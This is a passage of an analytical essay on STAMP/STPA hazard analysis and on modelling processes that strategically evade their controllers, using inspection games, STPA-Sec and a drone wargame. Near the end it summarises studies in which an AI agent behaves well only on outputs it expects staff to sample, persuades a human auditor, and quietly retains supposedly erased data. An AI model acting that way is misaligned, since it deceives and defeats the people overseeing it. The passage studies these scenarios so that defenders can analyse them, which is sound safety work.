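# Modelling a Controlled Process That Acts Strategically Against Its Controllers

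## How control structures work, and what makes a controlled process strategic

In safety engineering, a control structure is a diagram of the people, organisations and machines that keep a dangerous activity within limits. It shows the commands they pass down and the reports they send back up. It is part of STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general account of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented the model in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed it at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Analysts have since drawn control structures for aircraft, radiotherapy machines, missile defence and the regulation of medicines. Most of the controlled processes in these diagrams cannot foresee what their controllers will do. A firm that expects an inspection can, and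 perhaps so can a capable AI system under test, so it is not obvious that the same diagram works for them.

### The control loop and the hierarchy

Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts. Leveson objects that a modern system can have an accident even when every part works to specification. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although no component had failed. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during descent, the movement triggered its touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson's colleague John Thomas gives the impact speed as 50 miles an hour in *STPA Introduction* (2024).

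STAMP therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on a controlled process to keep it within limits. It sends commands and receives feedback. It also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process and how that state can change, and a rule for choosing commands based on those beliefs. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current temperature and the set temperature, while air traffic control needs a far richer model. Thomas takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to find out its state, and have a model of it. The lander's computer had a goal and working engines, but its model wrongly placed the craft on the ground.

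Control loops are arranged in a hierarchy. In Leveson's diagram of a typical regulated industry in the United States, Congress is at the top and passes laws. Regulatory agencies, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations are below it, and they influence companies through regulations, certification and the threat of penalties. Within a company, management gives operations managers a safety policy and resources, and operations managers give human operators procedures. The operators command automatic controllers, which drive the physical process. Accident reports, audits, maintenance records and complaints go back up the hierarchy. A parallel hierarchy covers the design and manufacture of the same equipment.

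Leveson deliberately uses "control" loosely. A regulator may prescribe every detail or set an objective and leave open how to meet it. Culture, insurance and self-interest also count as controls.

### Hazard analysis in four steps

Engineers use the model mainly through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding how a design could lead to an accident. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for practitioners divides it into four steps. A small reactor from MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching slides, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, can illustrate them. Catalyst flows into a vessel and starts a reaction that gives off heat, and water running through a condenser carries the heat away.

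The analyst starts with the losses that the people concerned will not accept, such as deaths from an explosion. The analyst then names the hazard, which is a state of the system that leads to such a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the reactor, the hazard is a temperature above some limit. Next, the analyst draws the control structure: an operator who starts and stops the process, a computer that opens and closes a water valve and a catalyst valve, and the valves themselves.

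The third step takes each command in turn and asks when it would be an unsafe control action, one that leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recognise four ways for that to happen and call the list provably complete. The controller can withhold the command, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. For the reactor the slides arrive at these:

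| Command | Unsafe to withhold | Unsafe to give | Unsafe timing | Unsafe duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | while catalyst valve is open | | more than X seconds after catalyst valve opens | stops before valve is fully open |
| Close water valve | | while catalyst valve is open | before catalyst valve closes | |
| Open catalyst valve | | while water valve is shut | more than X seconds before water valve opens | |
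| Close catalyst valve | while water valve is shut | | more than X seconds after water valve closes | stops before valve is fully shut |

Reversing an entry gives a constraint on the design: the computer must not open the catalyst valve while the water valve is shut.

The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect. For example, the computer might let catalyst in with no water running because its process model wrongly shows the water valve as open. That could happen if the valve's wiring signals only that power has reached the valve, not that the valve has moved. Leveson finds misleading signals of this kind in several major accidents, including Three Mile Island. A safe command could fail to take effect if the computer sends it correctly but the valve jams.

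### The company in the middle

The reactor, as the lower box in its loop, does whatever physics and the valves make it do. Higher up, the lower box is also a controller, because every box between the legislature and the machine belongs to two loops. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automation, which commands the aircraft's physical systems and takes commands from the crew. Company management is in the same position between the regulator and the plant, and it does more than pass on the regulator's standards. Leveson writes that management translates outside standards into its own policy, to which each project then adds detail.

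An arrow from regulator to company records only that a channel for the command exists, not that the company complies. The handbook explains this under the heading "A control structure does not assume obedience". Pilots sometimes disobey air traffic control for good reasons. Operators also ignore sound instructions without good reason, and their manager may have no way to find out. Leveson also cites work on power plants in which people offset safety improvements by adapting to them in ways that nobody had predicted.

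In Thomas's newer version of the fourth step, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), the analyst imagines a controller that receives correct feedback but still gives an unsafe command, and considers what reason it could have had. One possible reason lies in the controller's responsibilities, which include the end states it seeks. The design may fix these, a higher level may assign them during operation, or the controller may develop them itself. STAMP can therefore represent a controlled process that has purposes, or one that disobeys, so the criticism that it treats every controlled process as passive is too strong.

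The basic loop shows a process model inside the controller but none inside the controlled process. If the analyst draws a company as a controller, the company gets a process model too, but in the standard diagram it is a model of the plant below, not the regulator above. The method allows for more, since Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider a controller's beliefs about other controllers, mainly for coordination, and a company's beliefs about its regulator would fit there. Still, filling in the basic loop box by box will not prompt an analyst to ask what the company expects the regulator to do next.

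In Leveson's diagram, lobbying is one of the arrows that flow up to the legislature, along with accidents and public hearings, and upward arrows represent feedback. Yet Leveson and Thomas define control by its purpose: a controller acts to reach a goal, whereas feedback can come from something unaware of the goal. A company that lobbies does have a goal, but it has no authority over Congress, which is presumably why its lobbying does not count as control. Leveson and Thomas hold that mislabelling an arrow seldom matters, since the fourth step of the analysis examines faulty feedback anyway. This seems right for a sensor reading that arrives late. It is less convincing for a report that the sender has shaped to bring about a particular decision, unless the analyst also asks the questions about tampering that the handbook reserves for security work.

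### Passive and strategic processes

The relevant distinction depends on a controller's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose its actions. This distinction is not part of STAMP's own terminology. For example, if a controller's policy is "inspect one day in ten, at random", Tuesday's inspection is an action chosen under that policy.

A passive process is one whose response depends on the actions it receives and not on the policy behind them. Write *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ for the controller's actions up to time *t*, *w*ₜ for outside disturbances, and *x*ₜ for what the process does. Then a passive process follows some rule

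*x*ₜ = *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ),

and two policies that happen to issue the same actions get the same behaviour. A strategic process chooses its behaviour in the light of what it expects its controller to do, so the rule has one more term,

*x*ₜ = *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ, *π̂*),

where *π̂* is the process's estimate of the policy. To test which kind one has, hold the actions fixed and change the policy, or change what the process has learned about it. If the behaviour moves, the process is strategic.

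A heated room is clearly passive. Replacing a thermostat set to 20 degrees with one set to 25 doesn't change how the room warms over the next ten minutes, as long as both would keep the heater on for that time.

A population of bacteria is passive by the definition, though it is also adaptive. A hospital that relies on one antibiotic for years may find it working less and less well. This happens through selection, which acts only on the doses the bacteria have already met, so a plan to switch drugs next month has no effect on which cells survive today. But the population's response to a given dose changes with the history of doses, so a hospital that treats the cure rate as constant will make serious errors. A model that accounts for past doses would correct them without a theory of what bacteria expect.

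Suppose an employee updates her logbook on Thursdays because her supervisor checks it on Fridays. If the supervisor announces that the checks will move to Mondays, the employee may change her habits before the next check. With respect to the checks, she is strategic, while a colleague who keeps the logbook properly out of habit or conscience, regardless of who checks it or when, is passive. These labels describe how something responds to a particular policy, so a person is not automatically strategic.

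A firm under inspection is the clearest strategic case because it can learn about the agency's policy from many sources besides inspections. If the agency's budget falls by half, the firm can work out the new odds of inspection the same day. The definition is harder to apply if the firm learns about the policy only by counting past inspections. Its behaviour is then a function of the agency's actions, and an outside observer could not easily tell it from the bacteria. Unlike bacteria, though, the firm would use other evidence of the policy if it had any, such as a leaked rota or a memo about staff leave.

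Discussions of such processes tend to treat having goals, modelling one's controllers and opposing them as the same thing. Nearly all organisations have goals, and safety is usually not the main one. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that most organisations exist to sell products or pursue knowledge, and that employees can serve those ends very reliably while compromising safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to an International Space Station launch. An engineer who skimped on a check to meet that date would have had a goal that conflicted with safety, without necessarily thinking about the safety office.

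A strategic process, as defined above, needs some goal and some model of its controller, but it does not need to be hostile. Its model often makes the controller's job easier, as when a flight crew expects an instruction to descend and prepares for it. A process opposes its controller if it wants what the controller is there to prevent, or wants the control itself to fail. A vandal can be opposed in this way without knowing when the guard comes round.

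### The inspection example

The smallest case in which the distinction matters has one controller and one process. In each period, the process chooses whether to comply or violate, and the controller chooses whether to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice first. An inspection always catches a violation. The controller loses 1 whenever it inspects and 10 whenever it misses a violation, but a caught violation does no harm. The process gets 0 for complying, gains 1 from an undetected violation, and loses 4 if it is caught.

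| | Process complies | Process violates |
|---|---|---|
| Controller inspects | controller −1, process 0 | controller −1, process −4 |
| Controller does not inspect | controller 0, process 0 | controller −10, process +1 |

The process's payoffs do not include the controller's loss of 10. The process acts to gain 1, and the controller's loss is a by-product.

Suppose that the controller's records show violations in 5% of past periods, and that it treats this rate as a fixed property of the process. Staying away then has an expected harm of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per period, against a cost of 1 for inspecting. If it inspects with probability *p*, its expected loss is

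*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*p*,

which is smallest at *p* = 0. So it never inspects. For a general violation rate *v* the loss is 10*v* + *p*(1 − 10*v*), and the advice flips at *v* = 10%: below that rate never inspect, above it always inspect. A controller that reasons this way never finds a strict advantage in inspecting some of the time.

If the process is passive, the advice not to inspect is correct, and inspecting every period would waste 0.5 each time. If the process is strategic, it works out that there will be no inspections. Violating now brings 1 and complying brings 0, so it violates every period. The controller then loses 10 per period, twenty times the loss it had planned for and ten times the cost of constant inspection. The arithmetic was correct, but the 5% described how the process behaved under whatever inspection regime produced the records, and the controller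 used it to justify abolishing that regime.

The controller will notice a violation it missed, because the harm reveals it. Suppose the controller estimates the probability of a violation each period from the previous period alone, and the process knows this and does whatever benefits it most in the current period. After a violation, the estimate is 100%, so the controller inspects, and the process anticipates this and complies. The estimate then drops to zero, the controller stops inspecting, and the process violates again. Losses alternate between 10 and 1, averaging 5.5 per period.

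A longer memory helps, but not enough. If the controller averages over its whole record, the process ends up violating in about one period in ten, always undetected, and the controller inspects in the other nine. The controller's average loss is 1.9, still nearly double what it would lose by inspecting every time.

It would be unfair to attribute this calculation to STAMP. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, and their handbook denies that human behaviour meets the statistical assumptions behind failure probabilities. An STPA analyst would list "the controller does not inspect while the process is violating" as an unsafe control action whether the recorded figure was 5% or 0.5%. This entry has the same form as those for the reactor. But the reactor's temperature depends on whether water flows, regardless of the rule that controls the valve, whereas here the rule for inspecting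 may determine whether there is a violation to find. The resulting constraint is to inspect whenever the process violates. The controller cannot follow it without already knowing what an inspection is supposed to discover, unless it inspects in every period and loses 1 each time.

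## The view that intent does not change the control structure

One response to strategic processes is to leave the model as it is. Its main defenders work on computer security, where someone is trying to cause the loss. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) proposed a version of STPA for that setting, called STPA-Sec. They wanted analysts to pay less attention to attackers and more to the features of a system that let an attack do damage. Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, accepts that intent separates security from safety but adds that it "usually doesn't matter in prevention". The argument is about hackers and saboteurs, but if it is right, it should apply equally to a firm that hides violations from its inspector.

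### Hazards that name no culprit

The argument starts from the list of losses and hazards, which the analyst can draw up without knowing who or what might cause them. A nuclear power station has to produce electricity without releasing radioactivity, and a release is equally unacceptable whether a saboteur or a stuck valve caused it. The analyst can count an attack among the bad outside conditions that turn a hazard into a loss.

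On this view the control structure stays the same too, because a controller with a false process model gives the same bad command wherever the false information came from. An air defence crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft because a radio failed or because someone deceived them. Leveson analyses Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant. In her analysis the hazard is a centrifuge that spins too fast. The unsafe control action is a command to speed up when the centrifuge is already at its maximum speed, and one possible cause is that the speed in the controller's process model is lower than the actual speed. Either a fault or an attack could produce that error. She suggests a mechanical limiter or an analogue speed gauge, either of which would help in both cases.

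STPA-Sec therefore does not change the first three steps of STPA and adds deliberate acts only in the fourth, when the analyst generates loss scenarios. *SAFE and Secure* presents a different hazard analysis based on a similar idea, which classifies faults and an adversary's actions together by their effects.

Intent does not seem to change the lists, but it matters when the analyst judges whether a control is good enough. Suppose an engineer guards against false speed readings by fitting a second sensor. If each sensor gives a false reading on one day in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will be wrong on one day in a million. But an attacker who has found a way to falsify one sensor will probably use it on the other, so the second sensor adds almost nothing. The hazard, the unsafe control action and the diagram are the same in both cases, but the second sensor is an excellent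 control only against independent failures. Likewise, in the inspection example, never inspecting does little harm if the process is passive but is disastrous if it is strategic.

Leveson could fairly reply that she would never have trusted the one-in-a-million figure, since she rejects failure probabilities for systems like these. Her limiter works without one, because nothing an attacker does to the software can affect it. Unlike a faulty sensor, however, an attacker can find out about the limiter and look for a way to damage the centrifuges at a speed it allows.

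Intent would also not matter to this judgement if the analyst tested every control against the worst thing anyone could do. That rule is far more demanding than listing hazards without naming culprits, and an analyst can list hazards that way without adopting it.

### What a defender can change

The case for STPA-Sec also depends on the claim that defenders can redesign their own system but have little control over who attacks it, and may never learn an attacker's motives. A defence designed around one enemy can also fail against another. For example, a simple mistake in an operating procedure may let in a clumsy attacker, though defenders tend to assume that whatever stops skilled attackers will stop clumsy ones. So it makes sense to work on the system's weaknesses before considering the attackers.

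This is sound advice against a stranger who attacks over the internet from another country. It is much less convincing for people the defender can reward or punish. Insurance and self-interest, which Leveson counts as controls, work by changing what people choose to do. A regulator that doubles a fine gives a firm a reason not to exploit the weaknesses in its plant, without removing any of them. The claim fails altogether if the adversary is the controlled process, because changing how that process behaves is the controller's job.

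### Known and unknown threats

If a defender closes a weakness, nobody can use it, including attackers the defender has never heard of and insiders it had no reason to suspect. A system probably also has far fewer weaknesses than possible attackers, so an analyst who starts from the weaknesses has less to do and needs less intelligence about enemies. This is the most attractive part of the argument. The limiter, for example, prevents any command from pushing the centrifuge past its maximum speed, no matter who sends it.

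However, most controls close a weakness only partly. A lock resists only some tools, so the defender needs some idea of who will try to open it to decide whether it is strong enough. The argument was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary. A defender with a limited budget also needs it, because they have to choose which weaknesses to close, and an adversary may then move to those left open. Terrorism risk analysts have disagreed about how to model this response.

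The analyst may also overlook a weakness. Defenders of the method accept that nobody can prove a list of causes complete, because there is no formal model of the whole system and how it will operate. But an omission is usually worse if there is an adversary. A weakness that only a rare coincidence of faults would expose may do no harm for decades, whereas an attacker can search for it and then use it repeatedly.

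### Finding deliberate scenarios

STPA-Sec considers intent only at its last step, so that step has to account for all deliberate causes. In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) complain that STPA helps analysts find accidental causes but gives no guidance on deliberate ones. They add that STPA-Sec, although designed for security, does not distinguish deliberate scenarios from others.

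To remedy this, they combine STPA with attack-defence trees. Each tree starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it down into steps, with countermeasures attached to the steps they would block. The upper branches describe what the attacker wants, without referring to the system. Further down, the analyst considers how the attacker could interfere with each element of the control loop. Altawairqi and Maarek try this on an attack reported in 2014, in which intruders disabled the safety settings of a blast furnace at a German steel mill. Their ordinary STPA of the furnace already includes a scenario in which the operator misses a rise in temperature because the indicator looks normal. The tree adds the possibility that somebody is deliberately falsifying the temperature reading, and shows what that person must have done first.

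They also recommend profiling attackers' skills and motives to narrow the search, but warn that analysts should still consider attackers who fit no profile. This partly undoes the advice to begin with the system rather than its enemies. That may be unavoidable, because a search for deliberate scenarios has no obvious stopping point if it assumes nothing about the attacker.

Howard's doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety* (2019), describes the same problem in practice. Howard developed a joint analysis of safety and security in three versions. The second handled most security questions in the scenario step, much as STPA-Sec does, and had "limited success" when he tried it on a simplified model of Britain's smart electricity meters. The analyst had to consider at the same time every way in which control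 could fail and every way in which somebody might interfere. The step also started from control actions, so the analysis missed threats that left those actions alone. It would have missed, for example, a meter that spread malicious software through a customer's home network while still measuring electricity correctly.

That example also raises a doubt about the claim that the early steps are the same for safety and security, because people may need to imagine an adversary before they notice some possible losses. Harm to the customer's home network would be a loss whoever caused it, so it should have been on the list from the start. But the list came from a statement of what the metering system was for, and nobody reading that statement would think of home computers.

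Howard's final version, SE-STPA (Security-Enhanced Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), has a separate step for adversaries between the analysis of control actions and the search for causes. The analyst marks the points in the control structure where somebody could interfere, then records what each adversary wants, which of those points it can reach, what it knows and what it might do.

Howard bases the method on STAAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident & Attack Model and Processes), a revision of the accident model STAMP. STAMP draws heavily on the work of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who pictured a system drifting towards a boundary beyond which its performance is unacceptable. Howard draws two such boundaries that cross, one for safety and one for security. A design change can then move the system away from both, or away from one and towards the other. In his account, well-meaning staff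 also contribute to attacks when they reuse passwords or switch off a security feature that gets in their way, and an attacker exploits this.

In the smart meter example, Howard describes two adversaries. The first is a customer who interferes with the signal from the electricity supply to the meter in order to pay less. Howard requires the meter to raise an alert if a month's readings are more than 25% below the local average, and the billing system to flag any meter whose readings are more than 20% below its projection. The meter must also have seals that show tampering. The second adversary is an administrator of the billing system who has been pressured, perhaps through bribery or blackmail, to spread malicious software to the meters. Howard requires a second employee to confirm every change, and a log that ordinary administrators do not control.

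The meter thresholds are reasonable protection against a faulty sensor, because the size of a fault does not depend on where the thresholds are set. A customer who knows the rules, however, has a reason to stop at 19%. Someone with typical consumption who might otherwise have hidden half of it can hide 19% every month without triggering either check. The rules limit the theft without ending it, and because they influence how much the customer steals, the customer is a strategic process in the sense used here.

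An analyst could discover this on a second pass through SE-STPA by including the thresholds in what the customer knows, though the procedure does not specifically call for that. Howard says one can see the adversary as a "malicious environment", and he puts its actions where hazards would otherwise go in the analysis. But even a malicious environment does not normally study the controls and adjust to them. Howard also argues that nobody can constrain malicious actors directly, since by definition they act outside the rules. Yet his requirements for the administrator do constrain a malicious person, and the log may work partly because that person fears exposure.

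SE-STPA also adds formal modelling, which bears on whether a control is good enough. Howard objects that STPA has no check that a constraint removes the hazard it came from, so he has the analyst build a mathematical model of the system in a formal language, Event-B. Software can then look for constraints that contradict one another or leave the system stuck. This is an improvement, but the software can only test what the analyst has put into the model. In the meter model, which Howard built before he added the adversary step, the system accepts a reading if it carries the right identifying token and is no lower than earlier readings, so a dishonest reading that rises too slowly would pass.

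Howard applied the method to two simplified designs, the meters and a fleet of drones. He describes the adversary step as relatively immature and says it is unclear whether the method would work for large systems.

### A wargame with drones

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) report a more direct test of STPA-Sec in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. In March 2026 the three researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presented an exercise between a defending team, Blue, and an attacking team, Red. The system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. A single human operator told an AI agent what was needed, the agent sent missions to the drones, and an image-recognition model reported what their sensors picked up.

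Blue used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. Red used a modified form of it to design attacks. Red did not know the details of Blue's system, so it inferred from the drones' purpose what any such system would have to do, such as plan a route and avoid obstacles. Red identified five responsibilities, all of which were in Blue's design.

The results support the claim that losses and hazards do not depend on intent. Both teams listed the same four losses: death or injury, damage to equipment, failure to defend the base, and the loss of sensitive information. Their hazards were mostly the same too, though Blue missed the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues find the overlap unsurprising, because hazards do not depend on how engineers implement a system. However, Blue listed death or injury first and the loss of sensitive information last, while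 Red listed the loss of sensitive information first. If the order reflects priorities, intent changed how the teams ranked the losses, which matters to a defender who cannot protect everything.

Although there was agreement about hazards, Blue did not foresee many of the attacks. Red came up with 21 attacks, and 20 were relevant to Blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 succeeded at least partly.

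Three of the attacks could lead to the same unsafe control action, a drone giving no alert when an unidentified person is present, but their methods and outcomes differed. The first was to disguise intruders as friendly forces, which failed because Blue had a separate system for identifying its own people. The second was to confuse the image recognition with specially designed patterns. Blue had considered some defences, but Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical testing could show whether they would work. The third was to lure the drone away with decoys. Blue had no protection against this, and the attack succeeded.

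The decoys worked because the drone automatically leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous. This rule is sensible if ambiguous sights occur by chance, since an intruder would rarely arrive during a detour, but an adversary who knows the rule can make the two coincide. Red also suggested deliberately triggering the drones' fail-safes, which would let an attacker exploit a protection against accidents. An analyst who considered only accidents could correctly approve both features.

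It is harder to tell from the exercise whether closing weaknesses also stops unforeseen attacks, because Walsh and colleagues count the unanticipated attacks and the successful ones separately. With 11 unanticipated and 10 at least partly successful, at least one unanticipated attack must have failed, but that could be the one that was not relevant to Blue's system. The totals would fit whether nearly all of the unanticipated attacks succeeded or very few did.

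This exercise shows that a team can use STPA-Sec, identify nearly all the hazards that its attackers have in mind, and still fail to anticipate about half of the attacks. It does not show how often this happens, and another pair of teams might have produced quite different numbers. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, and Blue did anticipate 10, but no third team defended the same system by another method, so nobody knows how many Blue would have anticipated without it. The organisers also scored the exercise, and at least one result was too uncertain for them to decide. Both teams worked from versions of the same method, so Blue's hazard list was probably closer to the attacking team's than it would have been to a real attacker's.

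Red was also outside the system throughout, so its members had to guess at Blue's design and plan reconnaissance. A firm under inspection, by contrast, is part of the control structure and writes many of the reports the regulator relies on. In some attacks, Red tried to mislead the drones' AI agent from outside, but nobody in the exercise played an agent that withheld alerts from its operator for reasons of its own.

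## The view that the process should be modelled as a second controller

One way to represent a process that works against its controller from inside the control structure is to draw it as a second controller that acts on the official one. For example, while an inspector tries to keep a firm within the rules, the firm tries to keep the inspector from noticing when it breaks them. This needs no new kind of box, since company management in Leveson's diagrams already controls the plant below it. The modeller adds management's control over the regulator above it.

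### Drawing the second loop

The analyst adds to an ordinary control structure. In one example, a factory must clean its exhaust filters every week, and an inspector visits a few times a year.

A model that treats the factory as a second controller must give it goals and a decision rule. The factory's managers may want to keep production up and avoid fines, and the analyst can record these goals the way STPA records losses and hazards. For the factory, a fine is a loss and a visit on a day with dirty filters is a hazard. The decision rule may be as informal as a shift manager's habit of putting off the cleaning when an order is late and no visit seems likely.

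The next addition is a model of the inspector, which has no place in the standard loop. This model consists of whatever the managers believe about when she comes, what she examines and what would make her come sooner. The analyst should also trace the sources of these beliefs, such as earlier visits, a published budget or a friend at the agency. These sources are the feedback channels of the second loop, and few of them will be on the original diagram because nobody designed them.

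The analyst then re-examines everything the factory sends upwards as an action on the inspector. A monthly emissions report serves as feedback in the first loop and as an action in the second, where it makes a visit more or less likely. So the analyst has to ask both whether the report is accurate and what it will lead the inspector to do.

Finally, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by both the inspector and the factory. The inspector can fail to visit, visit on the wrong day or leave too early. The factory can withhold a report, send a false one, send one too late to matter, or keep its filters clean only until the inspector has gone. In both cases "unsafe" has to mean harmful to the public. An analyst who judged the second loop by the factory's own losses would list surprise visits as a hazard and recommend giving notice of them. The factory's losses matter only in the loss scenarios,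 where the analyst has to explain why the factory would do something unsafe.

The factory's model of the inspector could include her model of the factory, and so on, so the analyst also has to decide where to stop.

### The inspection example in both directions

Both parties in the inspection example are now controllers, so this section calls the original controller the inspector. The hazard is a violation in a period without an inspection. The inspector estimates the violation rate from a record of the process's choices to comply or violate, so each choice also acts on the inspector.

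| Who acts | Unsafe action | Loss scenario | Needs a model of the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | does not inspect during a violation | The record shows violations in 5% of periods, so she stays away and misses an accidental one | no |
| Inspector | does not inspect during a violation | She cancels for lack of staff, and the process hears of it and violates | **yes** |
| Inspector | stops inspecting too soon | One clean period brings her estimate down to zero, and the process, expecting this, violates in the next | **yes** |
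| Process | violates with no inspector present | Its staff make a mistake or do not know the rule | no |
| Process | violates at a chosen time | It violates only in periods that it expects to be free of inspection | **yes** |
| Process | complies for too short a time | It complies until the recorded rate falls below 10%, where she stops inspecting, and then violates | **yes** |

A process can sometimes escape inspection by coincidence, in which case it doesn't need to be modelled as a second controller. If a machine malfunctions every Thursday, an inspector who comes every Monday will miss the fault, but she will catch it if she moves her visits to Thursday. A process that responds strategically to her schedule will then malfunction on a different day.

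The scenario in which the process complies for too short a time is the hardest to find in the ordinary loop. An analyst using that loop would ask whether the inspector's feedback was missing, late or wrong, and it was none of these. The process did comply in the periods on record. The record misleads the inspector only because the process complied when it expected an inspection.

Searching in both directions is partly redundant, however. "The inspector stops too soon" and "the process complies too briefly" describe the same course of events. A careful analyst could find it from the inspector's side alone, provided that the process has a model of the inspector. Most of the benefit seems to come from that model, and the second search mainly prompts the analyst to use it.

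### Controllers that model one another

Work on teams in the STAMP tradition has already put models of other controllers into the diagram. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) concerns aircraft that fly together, some without a crew, and pilots who share tasks with automation. In its generic structure, each controller has models of its collaborators, of other controllers and of the process they share. The paper describes nine ways such controllers can interact. For example, they can share authority, hand it over, or close control loops for one another, as a co-pilot might by reading out an altitude the pilot needs.

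Kopeikin and colleagues also classify interactions along seven dimensions. One is intent, which can be cooperative, mixed or adversarial. Another is how the controllers exchange information, which can be by message, by observation, or not at all. With no exchange, each controller has to predict what the other will do. The inspection example fits this scheme well because the parties' motives at least partly conflict and neither sees the other's choice first, so each has to predict it.

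But they do little more than name the adversarial category in their presentation, and they don't analyse a case of it. All nine interactions are forms of collaboration. They illustrate the scheme with a system that prevents collisions between two aircraft, and presumably both crews want it to work.

Kopeikin and colleagues extended STPA to look for unsafe combinations of commands rather than single unsafe commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold either of two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With three controllers and three commands there are 2⁹ = 512, and they developed an algorithm to keep this growth manageable.

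The inspection example has only four combinations, one for each cell of its payoff table, and the unsafe one is a violation without an inspection. It is easy to find, but the remedies that suit a team would make it more likely. Two pilots who might each leave a task to the other should tell each other what they are about to do, but an inspector who told the process her plans would bring about the combination she wanted to avoid. Team members are also usually safer when they understand the situation in the same way, whereas a process that knows the inspector's plans can evade her more easily. An analyst can therefore borrow the structure and the combinations from this work, but not its assumption that better coordination is safer.

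Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), develops the framework into a full hazard analysis, called STPA-Teaming, for finding gaps, overlaps and mismatches in authority between controllers. Kopeikin applied it to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is some evidence that analysts find more when they consider how controllers depend on one another. The evidence is limited because a second look at any system may turn up something new, and because these aircraft were on the same side.

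### An AI system with goals of its own

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, come closer to modelling a process that opposes its controller. They wanted to give people who run systems containing AI a set of prompts for finding loss scenarios. In their basic arrangement, a human controls a process that includes an AI system. They allow for the AI to have its own model of the controller, and mention control inversion, in which the AI comes to control the people meant to control it.

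They give several reasons why the AI might not carry out a command. It might understand the system's purpose better than the person in charge, and refuse because obeying would be dangerous. It might optimise only some of the intended goals, or rank them differently. Or it might have separate goals and comply only with commands that support or do not conflict with them. In a related scenario, the AI appears to obey but is doing what it would have done anyway. The controller has no reason to worry until a new command conflicts with the AI's goals, and cannot foresee this from a long record of apparent obedience.

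Barrett and colleagues classify many of these cases as failures of the human's process model, which is reasonable because the human wrongly believes that the AI will obey. But this classification suggests that the human should learn what the AI is like and then act on that knowledge, which is harder with a strategic process. In the inspection example, a correct belief that the process is violating becomes false once the inspector acts on it. She needs to know how the process responds to her policy as well as how it has been behaving.

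They test their prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency, which uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag plans for bombings. Staff check the agent by sampling both flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, the agent knows how they choose the sample. It follows its instructions in the chats it expects them to check and ignores those instructions in the rest, so the staff overestimate how well it works and don't correct it. A bigger sample may not help. If the agent can predict which chats staff will check, raising the sample from one chat in ten to two still leaves it free to misbehave in the other eight, and the results look as good as before.

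This is nearly the inspection example, but Barrett and colleagues search for it in only one direction. They list unsafe control actions only for the human staff, such as taking a faulty agent out of service too late, and then look to the agent for causes. They do not list the agent's outputs as actions on the staff and ask when each would be unsafe. In a case this small, they probably miss little, because the two directions overlap so much.

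Barrett and colleagues' restrictions on scope matter more. Their analysis covers only the period when a system is in operation, and it leaves out managers and regulators above the human controller, interactions between AI systems, AI systems that act as controllers or assist them, and people who deliberately subvert control. It therefore excludes a company that answers to a regulator for its AI system, although the company may have its own reasons to make that system look safe. They also leave open whether their approach would work for AI systems far more capable than people.

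An agent's outputs can influence the people who oversee it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, considered an AI company that lets an agent run research experiments on confidential code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. A human auditor examines work that looks suspicious. In one scenario, the agent persuades the auditor to approve something the auditor would otherwise have rejected. Mylius traces this to a channel that exposes the auditor to the agent's arguments, the absence of a second check, and the lack of rotation among auditors, which lets the agent build a relationship with one of them. In another scenario, the agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit, and so keeps information that the company thinks it has erased. The analysis also includes causes unrelated to the agent's aims, such as managers who delay a shutdown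 to finish urgent research.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, based on a comparison with an earlier outline of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for the same situation. The outline's writers did not intend it to be exhaustive, so finding something they left out is a weak test, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have done as well. The persuaded auditor also came out of ordinary STPA, without a second loop. An analyst who thinks to ask about influence on the controller can therefore already represent it, and the second loop would make asking routine.

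### Influence without intent

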